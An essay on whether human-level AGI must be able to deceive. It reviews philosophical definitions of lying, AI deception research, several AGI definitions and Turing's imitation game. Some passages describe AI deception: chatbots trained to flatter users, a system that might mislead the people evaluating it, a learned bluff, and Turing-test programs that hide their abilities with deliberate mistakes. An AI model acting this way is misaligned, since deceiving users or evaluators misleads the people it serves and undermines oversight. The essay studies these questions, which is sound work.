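# Whether an AI That Matches Human Abilities Across All Tasks Must Also Be Able to Deceive

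## What do AGI, human-level and deception mean, and how does the argument run?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, unlike a chess program, which matches them only at chess. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says it was founded to build one. The argument starts from the fact that people bluff, flatter and lie, some of them well. An AI that matched people at everything would therefore have to be able to deceive them, which easily leads to the worry that it would. Whether either claim is right depends on what "AGI", "human-level" and "deception" mean.

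AGI has no agreed definition. In a quotation aired on the radio programme Science Friday, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", though other definitions require less. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term caught on around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to winning single games. Common definitions dropped physical work once it was clear that robots would keep struggling with tasks like doing laundry and turning doorknobs. "Human-level" is a more modest term. An AI is human-level at a task if it scores at least as well as a stated group of people. The choice of group matters because beating the average adult at chess is much easier than beating grandmasters. The term describes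 only the score and not how the machine gets it. A pocket calculator, for example, is far above human level at long division, but a schoolchild wouldn't recognise what it does as working out the answer.

### Deceiving, lying and being wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deception does not require words. In an example from Kant, a man deceives a thief by packing a suitcase as though leaving on holiday, so that the thief will think the house is empty and walk into a trap.

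A lie needs words, or an agreed substitute such as a nod. To lie is to tell another person something you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. A girl who tells her mother that she has no homework, when she knows she has plenty, is lying even if her mother doesn't believe her. She deceives her mother only if her mother believes her. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving the guards about where the man is. A true statement can also deceive. Suppose a woman is asked whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for a fortnight. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with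 him last night.

Many philosophers would not count an honest error as deception. If a student misreads a notice and tells a friend that Friday's lecture is cancelled, the friend ends up with a false belief, but the student believed it too.

Someone is honest when she says what she believes, and accurate when what she believes and says is true. A quiz contestant who sincerely answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but inaccurate. Her teammate, who knows it is Canberra but tells the next table it is Sydney, is well informed but dishonest. AI developers have often confused honesty with accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that developers treat tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty, so a model can look more honest merely because it knows more.

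### What counts as deception in a machine

All of these definitions presuppose a deceiver with beliefs and intentions, and researchers dispute whether AI systems have either. One response is to keep the philosophers' definition and specify what belief and intention look like from the outside. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the result. Call the possible deceiver S, the target T, and the claim at issue φ (the Greek letter phi). S deceives T about φ when

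1. S intentionally causes T's decision, D;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

Intends(S, D) ∧ Believes(T, φ) ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬Believes(S, φ)

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had seen that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it seen that φ is false. It intends an outcome if, had that outcome been certain anyway, it would have been content with some other course of action.

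Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game between two players, S and T. S is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack, which benefits T only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T holds off, plus 1 for doing what suits its type (a weak S would rather retreat). If a weak S retreats, T attacks and S gets only 1 point. If it defends, T holds off and S gets 2, so it bluffs. T holds off as it would if it could see that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it could see that S was weak, so by the test T falsely believes that S is strong. If T could never attack, a weak S would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. S does not pass the test for believing itself strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. A simple learning program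 with no safeguard learned this bluff, and the definition does not depend on whether the program has an inner life.

The other response is to drop intention from the definition. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call an AI deceptive if it regularly leads others to believe false things in pursuit of some result other than the truth. They add that it need not literally have beliefs or goals. It also need not aim at false beliefs as such, so a chatbot that agrees with users' mistakes because developers trained it to please them counts as deceptive, though one that says something false by accident does not. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes a similar line and borrows the reasoning from research on animal behaviour, where researchers can't ask their subjects about their intentions.

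The choice of definition matters most when the same false statement could have different causes. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give three possible explanations. The system may have no information and fill the gap with something plausible. It may have learned the unfavourable evidence but also learned to agree with users, because training rewarded agreement. Or the user's false belief may serve an objective the system has, such as keeping the user engaged. Shi and colleagues call all three deception. Park and colleagues would exclude gap-filling, and the intention-based definition clearly covers only the third case. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) also requires that the system represent the facts accurately in private while presenting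 a false picture of them.

A transcript alone is sometimes not enough to tell these apart. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on inside information and one to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it outputs that it will trade and won't admit it. That looks like a plan to deceive, but the program didn't choose concealment for its effect on anyone. Park and colleagues presumably wouldn't count this as deception either, since the program pursues no outcome, but a tester who looks only at outputs could easily mistake it for deception.

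Better evidence comes from changing what the target believes and watching whether the behaviour changes too. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind compare a stick insect, which cannot help looking like a twig, with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play, and a poker player who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The researchers think that whether a behaviour is a learned habit or an attempt to change someone's beliefs is hard to answer for current language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), and in the worst case may have no definite answer.

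Ren and colleagues avoid part of the problem by stipulation. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, then put it under pressure and check whether it contradicts that answer. They write intent into the scenarios instead of testing for it. Smith and colleagues point out that a prompt may change what the model believes instead of making it lie, in which case its false answer is honest.

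The functional definition is good enough for someone who wants to know whether users will end up with false beliefs, and debating machine minds would only delay the answer. The definition is much less useful for predicting what a system will do when its developers try to correct it. Developers can measure flattery and train a system to do less of it, but a system that misleads people to achieve an aim might also mislead whoever is measuring its behavior.

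### Being able to and tending to

An accountant knows that nobody ever checks a particular line of her tax return. She could leave out some income without being caught, but she declares all of it every year. She has the capability to deceive the tax office but very little propensity to do so. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do.

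Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. More of a capability never hurts. If θ is a system's level of ability and b the difficulty of a task, its chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and a sets how steeply. A propensity can be too strong or too weak for the job. Offer someone $10 for certain, $30 at even odds, or $500 at one chance in a hundred, and the timid take the ten while the reckless go for the five hundred, although the middle option is worth most on average. So for a propensity Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one,

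σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)),

and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and b₁ and b₂ are the edges of the range that suits the task.

Test scores alone don't show what a system is able to do, because they reflect both its abilities and its inclinations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues mention a system with strong communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Such a system may be able to manipulate people but not be inclined to. Before calling it incapable of deceiving, a tester would have to set it the task, get it to try seriously, and see it fail.

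### The argument

With the terms in place, the argument from AGI to deception goes like this.

1. AGI matches people at every cognitive task. *(Can be denied.)*
2. Deceiving is one of those tasks, or is part of some of them. *(Can be denied.)*
3. So AGI can deceive.
4. Whatever can deceive as people do will tend to. *(Can be denied.)*
5. So AGI will deceive as people do.

Step 1 fails if AGI only has to match people at most tasks, or at the tasks employers pay for. It also fails if the idea of AGI is confused. That is roughly the view of Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, who told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in people or machines.

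Step 2 looks safer. Bluffing is part of poker, and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky included office politics in his 1970 list of what machines would soon do. Someone could still reply that deceiving is just one way people use talking, planning and guessing what others think, rather than a task in its own right.

If deception is only "part of" how people do a task, step 3 follows only if nobody could do the task as well honestly. One house seller may get a good price by lying about the lowest offer she would accept, while another may get the same price through patience and a good knowledge of the street. Because "human-level" refers only to how well a task is done, a machine that never misstated anything could match both sellers.

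The argument also depends on which kind of deception step 3 means. Even a program that can only play poker can deceive in the functional sense. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding in 2019, as Park and colleagues recount. The behavioural version of the intention-based definition is more demanding, but steps 1 and 2 might still show that an AI meets it, since it too refers only to what an agent does under various conditions. Those steps cannot show that an AI has an intention that makes no difference to behaviour, because matching a score doesn't require one.

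Step 4 moves from the claim that an AI can deceive to the claim that it will. If the step is meant to hold without exception, the accountant is a counterexample. If it is a claim about what is likely, it needs evidence on how often those who can deceive do so, and what makes them do it. The phrase "as people do" is also ambiguous. It could mean as often as people, in the same kinds of situations, or for the same reasons, and a machine might fit only one of these descriptions.

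### Three meanings of "should"

People who say that an AGI should have human capacities for deception can mean different things by "should". They may mean that it follows from the definition of AGI, just as the angles of a triangle should add up to 180 degrees. Steps 1 to 3 are an argument for that claim, and readers can check it by seeing which tasks the definitions cover.

They may instead be making a forecast, as in "the train should be here by nine". Deception would then arise in practice because of how developers build these systems, even if no definition required it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made such a forecast in a 2023 interview quoted by Park and colleagues. He said that a machine much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned it "from us". Experiments on training can provide evidence about such forecasts, and a generally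 capable system that couldn't deceive would refute them.

"Should" may also be a recommendation, in which case the claim is that developers ought to build in the capacity to deceive. A bank might want a machine that can play a convincing fraudster so that its staff learn to spot one, but might not want that machine talking to customers. Whether building in the capacity is a good idea is a separate question from whether a definition of AGI includes it or training tends to produce it. Hinton expected machines to become good at manipulation, and he raised this as a danger.

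## Do the published definitions of AGI ask for an ability to deceive?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) includes deception in its list of abilities expected of a generally intelligent system. Most other definitions don't mention it. Some of these include it implicitly, because they cover everything people do or everything that earns a reward. Others contain a qualifier, usually "most", that would allow a system that can't deceive to count as AGI. The first step of the argument, that AGI matches people at every cognitive task, is therefore stronger than most published definitions.

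### The early definitions

The earliest known definition comes from a paper on future arms races, Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) quotes him as describing systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Armies stage feints and send false radio messages, and planning these takes intelligence, so the definition implies an ability to deceive. Gubrud expected cunning to count for little in the kind of war he feared, writing that clever tactics are "irrelevant if your enemy can simply blow you up". Burnell and colleagues quote the same definition without the words "industrial or military", which weakens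 the implication, because some operations, such as a bakery's, can be run honestly.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. He suggested it for a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who defined AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones. A machine could meet this definition by solving problems in chemistry, law and logistics without ever misleading anyone. But Morris and colleagues summarise Legg and Goertzel's idea differently, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Nearly every adult can lie and sometimes get away with it, so if lying counts as a task, this second wording includes it.

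A small change of wording can remove the need for an ability to deceive. Murray Shanahan's definition, which Morris and colleagues also discuss, requires a system that can learn to perform "as broad a range of tasks as a human". A system could meet this definition without being able to do every task a human can. For example, a machine that could not lie but could translate between whale calls and English might have as broad a range as any person.

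Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects to tying AGI to human performance because doing so is anthropocentric and hard to quantify. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. He also gives a rule for comparing systems, under which A is more adaptable than B if A completes every task that B completes and others too. Human scientists can deceive, for example by telling a colleague that a bad talk went well. Taken strictly, the rule means that a machine unable to do this would not match a human scientist, even if it were very good at experiments.

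### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, deceiving matters only where it is part of paid work, and a system needs to outperform humans at only most of that work. Some people are paid to deceive, including undercover detectives, professional poker players, and the testers whom companies hire to trick their own staff into giving away passwords. In other jobs, such as selling houses, a bluff may sometimes help. A machine could do worse than people at all of these jobs and still outperform them at most paid work, which includes a great deal of bookkeeping, programming and driving.

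Morris and colleagues criticise the charter for covering some human abilities only indirectly. Emotional intelligence, for instance, has no market price of its own, though it may help someone run a company. Under the charter, the ability to deceive likewise matters only to the extent that people without it do their jobs worse.

Two other proposals measure how much money an AI can make instead of which jobs it can do. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft have treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. He called an AI that could do this "artificial capable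 intelligence" rather than AGI. Neither test requires deception, but both would reward it when it was profitable and went undetected. Morris and colleagues raise a related objection to Suleyman's test: aiming only at profit could encourage a system to pursue it in ways people don't want.

The most demanding wording comes from the surveys in which Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), the surveys define this as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This covers every task rather than most, so the machine has to be better at deceiving people if any worker's tasks include it.

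The survey question exempted aspects of tasks for which being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. This excludes the part of the undercover detective's work that involves joining a gang in person, since he has to be a human being to do it. He may also spend months online persuading a suspect that he wants to buy stolen cars, and that part still counts because it takes only typed messages and a convincing story. The suspect might well trust him less if he knew he was dealing with a machine, but a machine that passes itself off as human gets the same trust by deceiving him, so the exemption doesn't remove deception from the task.

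### Reward in every possible environment

Legg returned to the problem with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any machine, including one with nothing like a human body or human senses, so they dropped human tasks altogether. They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards, much as an experimenter rewards a rat with food. Its intelligence is

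Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra digit halves the environment's weight. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) roughly summarizes an agent's intelligence as the sum of its performance across all these environments, with simpler ones counting for more. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest score.

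The formula contains no term for deceiving. But if E includes every environment a computer could run, it includes some with another player whom the agent can fool. The war game described earlier is one, if the opponent's behaviour is written into the program. A strong player earns 3 points by defending, and a weak one earns 2 by bluffing or 1 by retreating. The player is strong nine times in ten, so an agent that bluffs when weak can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, and one that cannot bluff can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The second agent's universal intelligence is lower by 0.1 times the weight of that game, and it loses a little more in every other environment where misleading someone raises the score.

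V, though, measures the reward an agent earns, not the reward it could earn. An agent that could bluff but always declined to would get 2.8, the same as one that couldn't bluff. Every other definition here can be read as concerning only what a system is able to do, but this one favors agents that actually deceive wherever deceiving increases their reward. E also contains environments in which liars get caught and lose, and the best agent would tell the truth there.

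An agent that never deceives may score only slightly lower. Simulating an opponent who can be fooled takes a longer program than simulating a maze, and longer programs get less weight. If the program is 100 bits longer, the environment's weight is smaller by a factor of about a million trillion trillion. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about intelligence tests for animals. They write that deception becomes important only with relatively intelligent social animals, such as birds and apes, while tests for simpler animals look at things like memory and counting.

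The weights also depend on which programming language the programs are written in. Bennett points out that a suitable choice of language can make any software agent score as optimal, presumably including one that never misleads anybody. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* notes that the set E could also be smaller. If it held only single-player puzzles, deception would earn no reward.

A more basic problem with relying much on the formula here is that nobody can calculate the score exactly, and no particular value of it means "human-level". Legg told the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that he and Hutter were not trying to define intelligence "in the human sense", and that human intelligence was only one case of something wider. The formula shows that a very general agent would gain from being able to deceive, but not that a machine has to deceive to match people.

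### Levels of AGI: most tasks

In 2023, Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind wrote *Levels of AGI*, which again defines AGI by reference to humans. The paper compares nine definitions, including [Turing's test](#), and draws six principles from them.

The first is that a definition should concern capabilities, not processes. A system needn't think as people do, or be conscious, so long as it gets the results. By this standard, a system would count as able to deceive if it could leave people with the false beliefs that a human deceiver would have given them, however it did so.

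"Levels of AGI" grades systems by how well they perform and by how many tasks they perform that well. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "Expert AGI" reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Exceptional AGI" at least the 99th. These levels compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. The comparison group would be nearly everyone for everyday lying, and poker players for bluffing at poker.

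Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure for how many tasks make up "most". They expect it to be very high but probably short of 100%, because individual people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent. A person who lies badly, for example, is no less intelligent for it. If one in fifty tasks in the benchmark required deception, a system that failed only those would pass 98% of it, which might well be enough to qualify as AGI.

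Another of their remarks, taken literally, would disqualify a system that can't lie. They write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, a tester need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Lying is such a task. They dismiss failures that are "so specialized or atypical as to be practically irrelevant", but lying is not a specialised skill. The word "most" is probably the better guide, since it is part of the definition and the other remark is advice about testing. Still, they leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory. They emphasise learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

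Whether an AGI benchmark should test for deception is a separate question, which Morris and colleagues call controversial. They "lean on the side of including such capabilities", naming deceiving, persuading and advanced biochemistry as examples, because most such skills have good uses as well as harmful ones. Testers would run the system in a sandbox, cut off from anything it could damage. Another of the six principles defines AGI by what a system could do, not by what anyone has deployed it to do, so a system could show the ability by misleading a volunteer in a laboratory without ever misleading a customer. However, Morris and colleagues worry that a public benchmark would give malicious people a target to train towards.

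Very few people can do advanced biochemistry, yet it is on the list, so the skills cannot all have been included because people typically have them. The proposal makes more sense as a way to find out what a powerful system can do, especially since Morris and colleagues also warn that a system more capable than its operators might deceive them. Including deception in the benchmark does not make it a condition of being an AGI, and a system could fail that item and still pass overall.

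### *A Definition of AGI*: ten domains and no lying

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted something that testers could score. They define AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and as skilled at mental work as a well-educated adult, and they turn this into a percentage. There are ten domains, each worth 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
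- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A total of 100% signifies AGI.

None of the abilities in these domains is deception. The closest is theory of mind, which sits under on-the-spot reasoning and is worth 2%. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. To earn the 2%, a system must do at least as well as people on two existing sets of such questions, which means scoring at least 87.5% on one and 85.4% on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned the full 2% in 2025. Someone trying to deceive Mary would also need to work out what she doesn't know, but none of the questions requires the system to deceive anyone.

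Another item penalises false statements, since part of the mark for retrieving memories depends on not making things up. A tester might ask what key strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and a good answer is that he never fought one. This tests accuracy rather than honesty, but a system gains nothing on it by misleading the tester.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain that their definition includes interpersonal skills in several places: empathy under common sense, reading faces under image captioning, and theory of mind under reasoning. They also include a little advocacy, because one writing task is to argue for or against making remote work the default. But an AI can do all of this without trying to give anyone a false belief.

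The omission of deception probably has more to do with the history of psychology than with any view about lying. The ten domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistics on ability tests. Many of those tests use word lists, number series and shapes to rotate. If psychologists had regularly tested how well people bluff, the theory might have included that ability.

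So the score doesn't fully match the one-sentence definition. A well-educated adult can lie, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that they focus on capabilities such people frequently possess. They also concede that their account of intelligence isn't exhaustive. A critic could use their definition to argue that deception belongs on the list. But they stipulate that 100% signifies AGI, and a system can reach 100% without being able to deceive.

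### The 2026 framework: deception by name

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, whose authors again include Legg and Morris, also has ten headings, which Burnell and colleagues call faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. An appendix divides each faculty into smaller abilities. Under social cognition, it lists social perception (reading faces and tones of voice), theory of mind, and four social skills, which are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion.

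The entry defines deception as misleading people, in pursuit of some goal, by "hiding or disguising intentions or actions". This is narrower than the philosophers' definition. It covers Kant's man with the suitcase, because he disguises his intentions. A student who lies to a rival by saying that Friday's lecture has been cancelled fits less easily, because his lie is about a lecture rather than his own intentions or actions. He does hide his intention to mislead, but that is true of every liar. The entry also includes a caution that the ability could be considered harmful depending on the context. The same caution appears for persuasion but not for negotiation.

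Deception is a little odd as an item on the list, because Burnell and colleagues define social skills as recognising, understanding and acting according to social norms or expectations, and most lies break a norm. Some lies do follow one, such as a guest's praise for an overcooked dinner, which the host expects. A system that could tell only that sort of lie would fit in socially, but it would hardly have the ability that the entry describes.

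The paper introduces the whole taxonomy as a set of abilities that a generally intelligent system "should be expected to exhibit". This "should" is closest to the first of the three meanings set out earlier, in which something follows from what AGI is. It isn't a recommendation to build machines that deceive people. Burnell and colleagues also call the taxonomy a starting point and think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems. They don't say which, so someone who thought deception was one of them could accept the framework without that entry.

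They also separate the ability from the conduct, and put what a system tends to do, including how willing it is to take risks and how well it fits human values, under the heading "system propensities". They describe propensities as critical to decisions about deployment but leave a full account to other work. A system that could deceive when asked but otherwise never did would therefore fully satisfy this entry.

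The framework includes no test for the entry, so it cannot yet be used to compare today's systems with people on it. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the post that announced the framework, lists social cognition among the five abilities with the greatest shortage of good tests. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for designing such tests.

### Scoring a system that cannot deceive

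Imagine a system that equals people at everything except deceiving, at which it scores nothing. Suppose too that the gap does no damage elsewhere, so that it negotiates as well as people who bluff. (Whether developers could really remove one ability and leave the rest alone is a question for later.)

A system that matches humans at everything except deception can score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because no item tests for deception. It can also qualify as a Competent AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition, because it matches skilled adults at most tasks.

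Burnell and colleagues' 2026 framework is stricter. They propose giving the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then ranking the system among those adults on each of ten faculties. They set no threshold for AGI, but they write that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Whether a system that cannot deceive would fall short therefore depends on whether a zero for deception would bring its overall social cognition score below the human median.

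That in turn depends on how testers combine the scores. The paper leaves this open, mentioning both simple aggregation and more sophisticated statistical models. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the social cognition score is the plain average of six percentile scores, one for each ability listed under it. A system that scored 0 on deception would then need to average the 60th percentile on the other five abilities to reach the median, since 300 ÷ 6 = 50. If it were at the 55th percentile on all five, its average would be about 46, and if it were at the 50th, like a typical person, about 42.

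How much deception counts depends on the scoring rule. The six abilities come under three headings, and a tester might average the headings instead. Deception would then make up a quarter of the social skills score and a twelfth of the total. Or the tester might judge a faculty by its weakest part.

| Rule for combining the scores (deception at 0) | Other five at 50 | Other five at 55 | Other five at 60 |
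|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six abilities | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Average of the three headings | 46 | 50 | 55 |
| Lowest of the six | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system is the same in every row. At the 55th percentile, it scores below people under the first rule and just about matches them under the second. So even in the one framework that names deception, whether a system must be able to deceive depends on the scoring rule, which the framework doesn't yet specify.

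### Whose list?

The table below compares the main definitions. "Implied" means that, if deceiving counts as a task, the wording covers it without mentioning it.

| Definition | Scope of tasks | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence | Implied |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | A variety of complex problems, including new ones | Absent |
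| Legg and Goertzel, as Morris and colleagues summarise them | Cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Implied |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler ones counting more | Implied wherever it earns reward |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Most economically valuable work | Absent; "most" excuses it |
| Grace and colleagues' surveys | Every task of human workers, ignoring advantages of being human | Implied |
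| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Most cognitive tasks | Not required, though they favour testing for it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Ten domains taken from human ability tests | Absent |
| Burnell and colleagues, 2026 | Ten faculties, each with listed abilities | Expected by name; its weight is undecided |

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) think that asking which row of this table is correct is the wrong question. They argue that intelligence is like health or well-being, because defining it partly means saying which abilities are desirable. People who present a definition as purely technical hide that judgement, they say, and they give universal intelligence as an example. They also object to OpenAI's definition because it puts economic value first, although that priority is disputed.

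Measurements can show that people lie, and how well, but whoever defines AGI has to decide whether a machine's inability to lie should count as a defect. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, decides this openly by stipulating that "human-level" excludes negative, undesirable features, though his examples are emotional biases and false memories and he doesn't mention lying. Morris and colleagues are also fairly open about it. One of their principles is that benchmarks should use tasks that people value, and they defend testing for deception on the grounds that deception has socially positive uses.

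The lists are still useful despite this objection, because readers can see what each one includes, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. But the objection does mean that looking up the definition of AGI can't settle whether AGI must be able to deceive. Aguilera Briones adds that it matters who chooses the definition, because they also determine when a company can announce that AGI has arrived. A company whose system refused to lie would have a reason to prefer a definition that doesn't require deception. Whoever writes the first test for Burnell and colleagues' entry on deception will have to decide what the machine should lie about and to whom.

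## Why did Turing's test ask a machine to pass as human?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what became the best-known test of machine intelligence, in which a machine tries to convince an interrogator that it is human. Turing wanted to compare the mental abilities of machines and people without their bodies revealing which was which. He didn't think lying was a mark of intelligence, but a machine has to deceive the interrogator to win his game, whatever else it can do.

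### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, calls the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaces it with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y, sends them typed questions, and has to say which is the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. Asked about his hair, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thinks her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the real woman, but this won't help much, because the man can say the same.

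Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The machine only has to fool the interrogator as often as a man would, so the game tests for human-level performance at a single task, deceiving someone.

Turing doesn't say clearly whether the machine should pretend to be a woman or just a human being. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, read him literally and have it pretend to be a woman. Most people play the simpler version, in which the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person, and later in his paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man. In the original game, the machine's score is compared with that of a man who is also pretending, but in the simpler version the machine has to lie about being human while its human rival only has to be honest.

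*Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) says the man-and-woman game is clearly a game of deception, but holds that the simpler version is about authenticity, or whether the interrogator can accept a computer as a thinking agent. That may be the simpler version's purpose, but to win, a machine still has to say yes when the interrogator asks whether it is human.

Turing disguised the machine to keep bodies out of the comparison, hiding the players and having them type. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, or in penalizing it for doing badly in beauty contests. Typed questions could also cover almost any subject. He mentions a version without the rival player, which examiners already used to find out whether a student understood something or had learned it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a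 summer's day". The writer replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, and the writer objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. These answers would show just as much understanding if the examiner knew they came from a machine.

### Making mistakes on purpose

One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't point out the mistake. He later considers the objection that an interrogator could use arithmetic problems to unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy", and replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

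The interrogator can check the machine's sum with a pencil and find the mistake without affecting the machine's chances of passing as human. Those chances depend on whether he concludes that anyone who makes that sort of mistake must be human.

A machine can therefore lose the game by being too good. A machine that adds correctly in an instant is better at arithmetic than one that waits half a minute and gets a digit wrong, but it is worse at the imitation game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, makes the general point that the test discourages highly intelligent behaviour, because a computer that seemed inhumanly clever would give itself away.

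Turing saw that the test was unfair to machines. If a man pretended to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play the game well.

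Given that reply, passing the test is good evidence of intelligence, but failing it isn't evidence that a machine lacks intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the same reading of Turing, with the example of an intelligent machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds. An interrogator could identify this machine just by asking, "Are you a machine?"

### An artificial con artist

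Hayes and Ford wanted AI researchers to give up the test as a goal. To win, they argued, a machine would have to hide its inhuman talents, keep track of the impression it was making, and persuade the judge that its human opponent was the machine. They called such a machine "an artificial con artist". They found examples in the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's test. One winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written paragraphs full of information.

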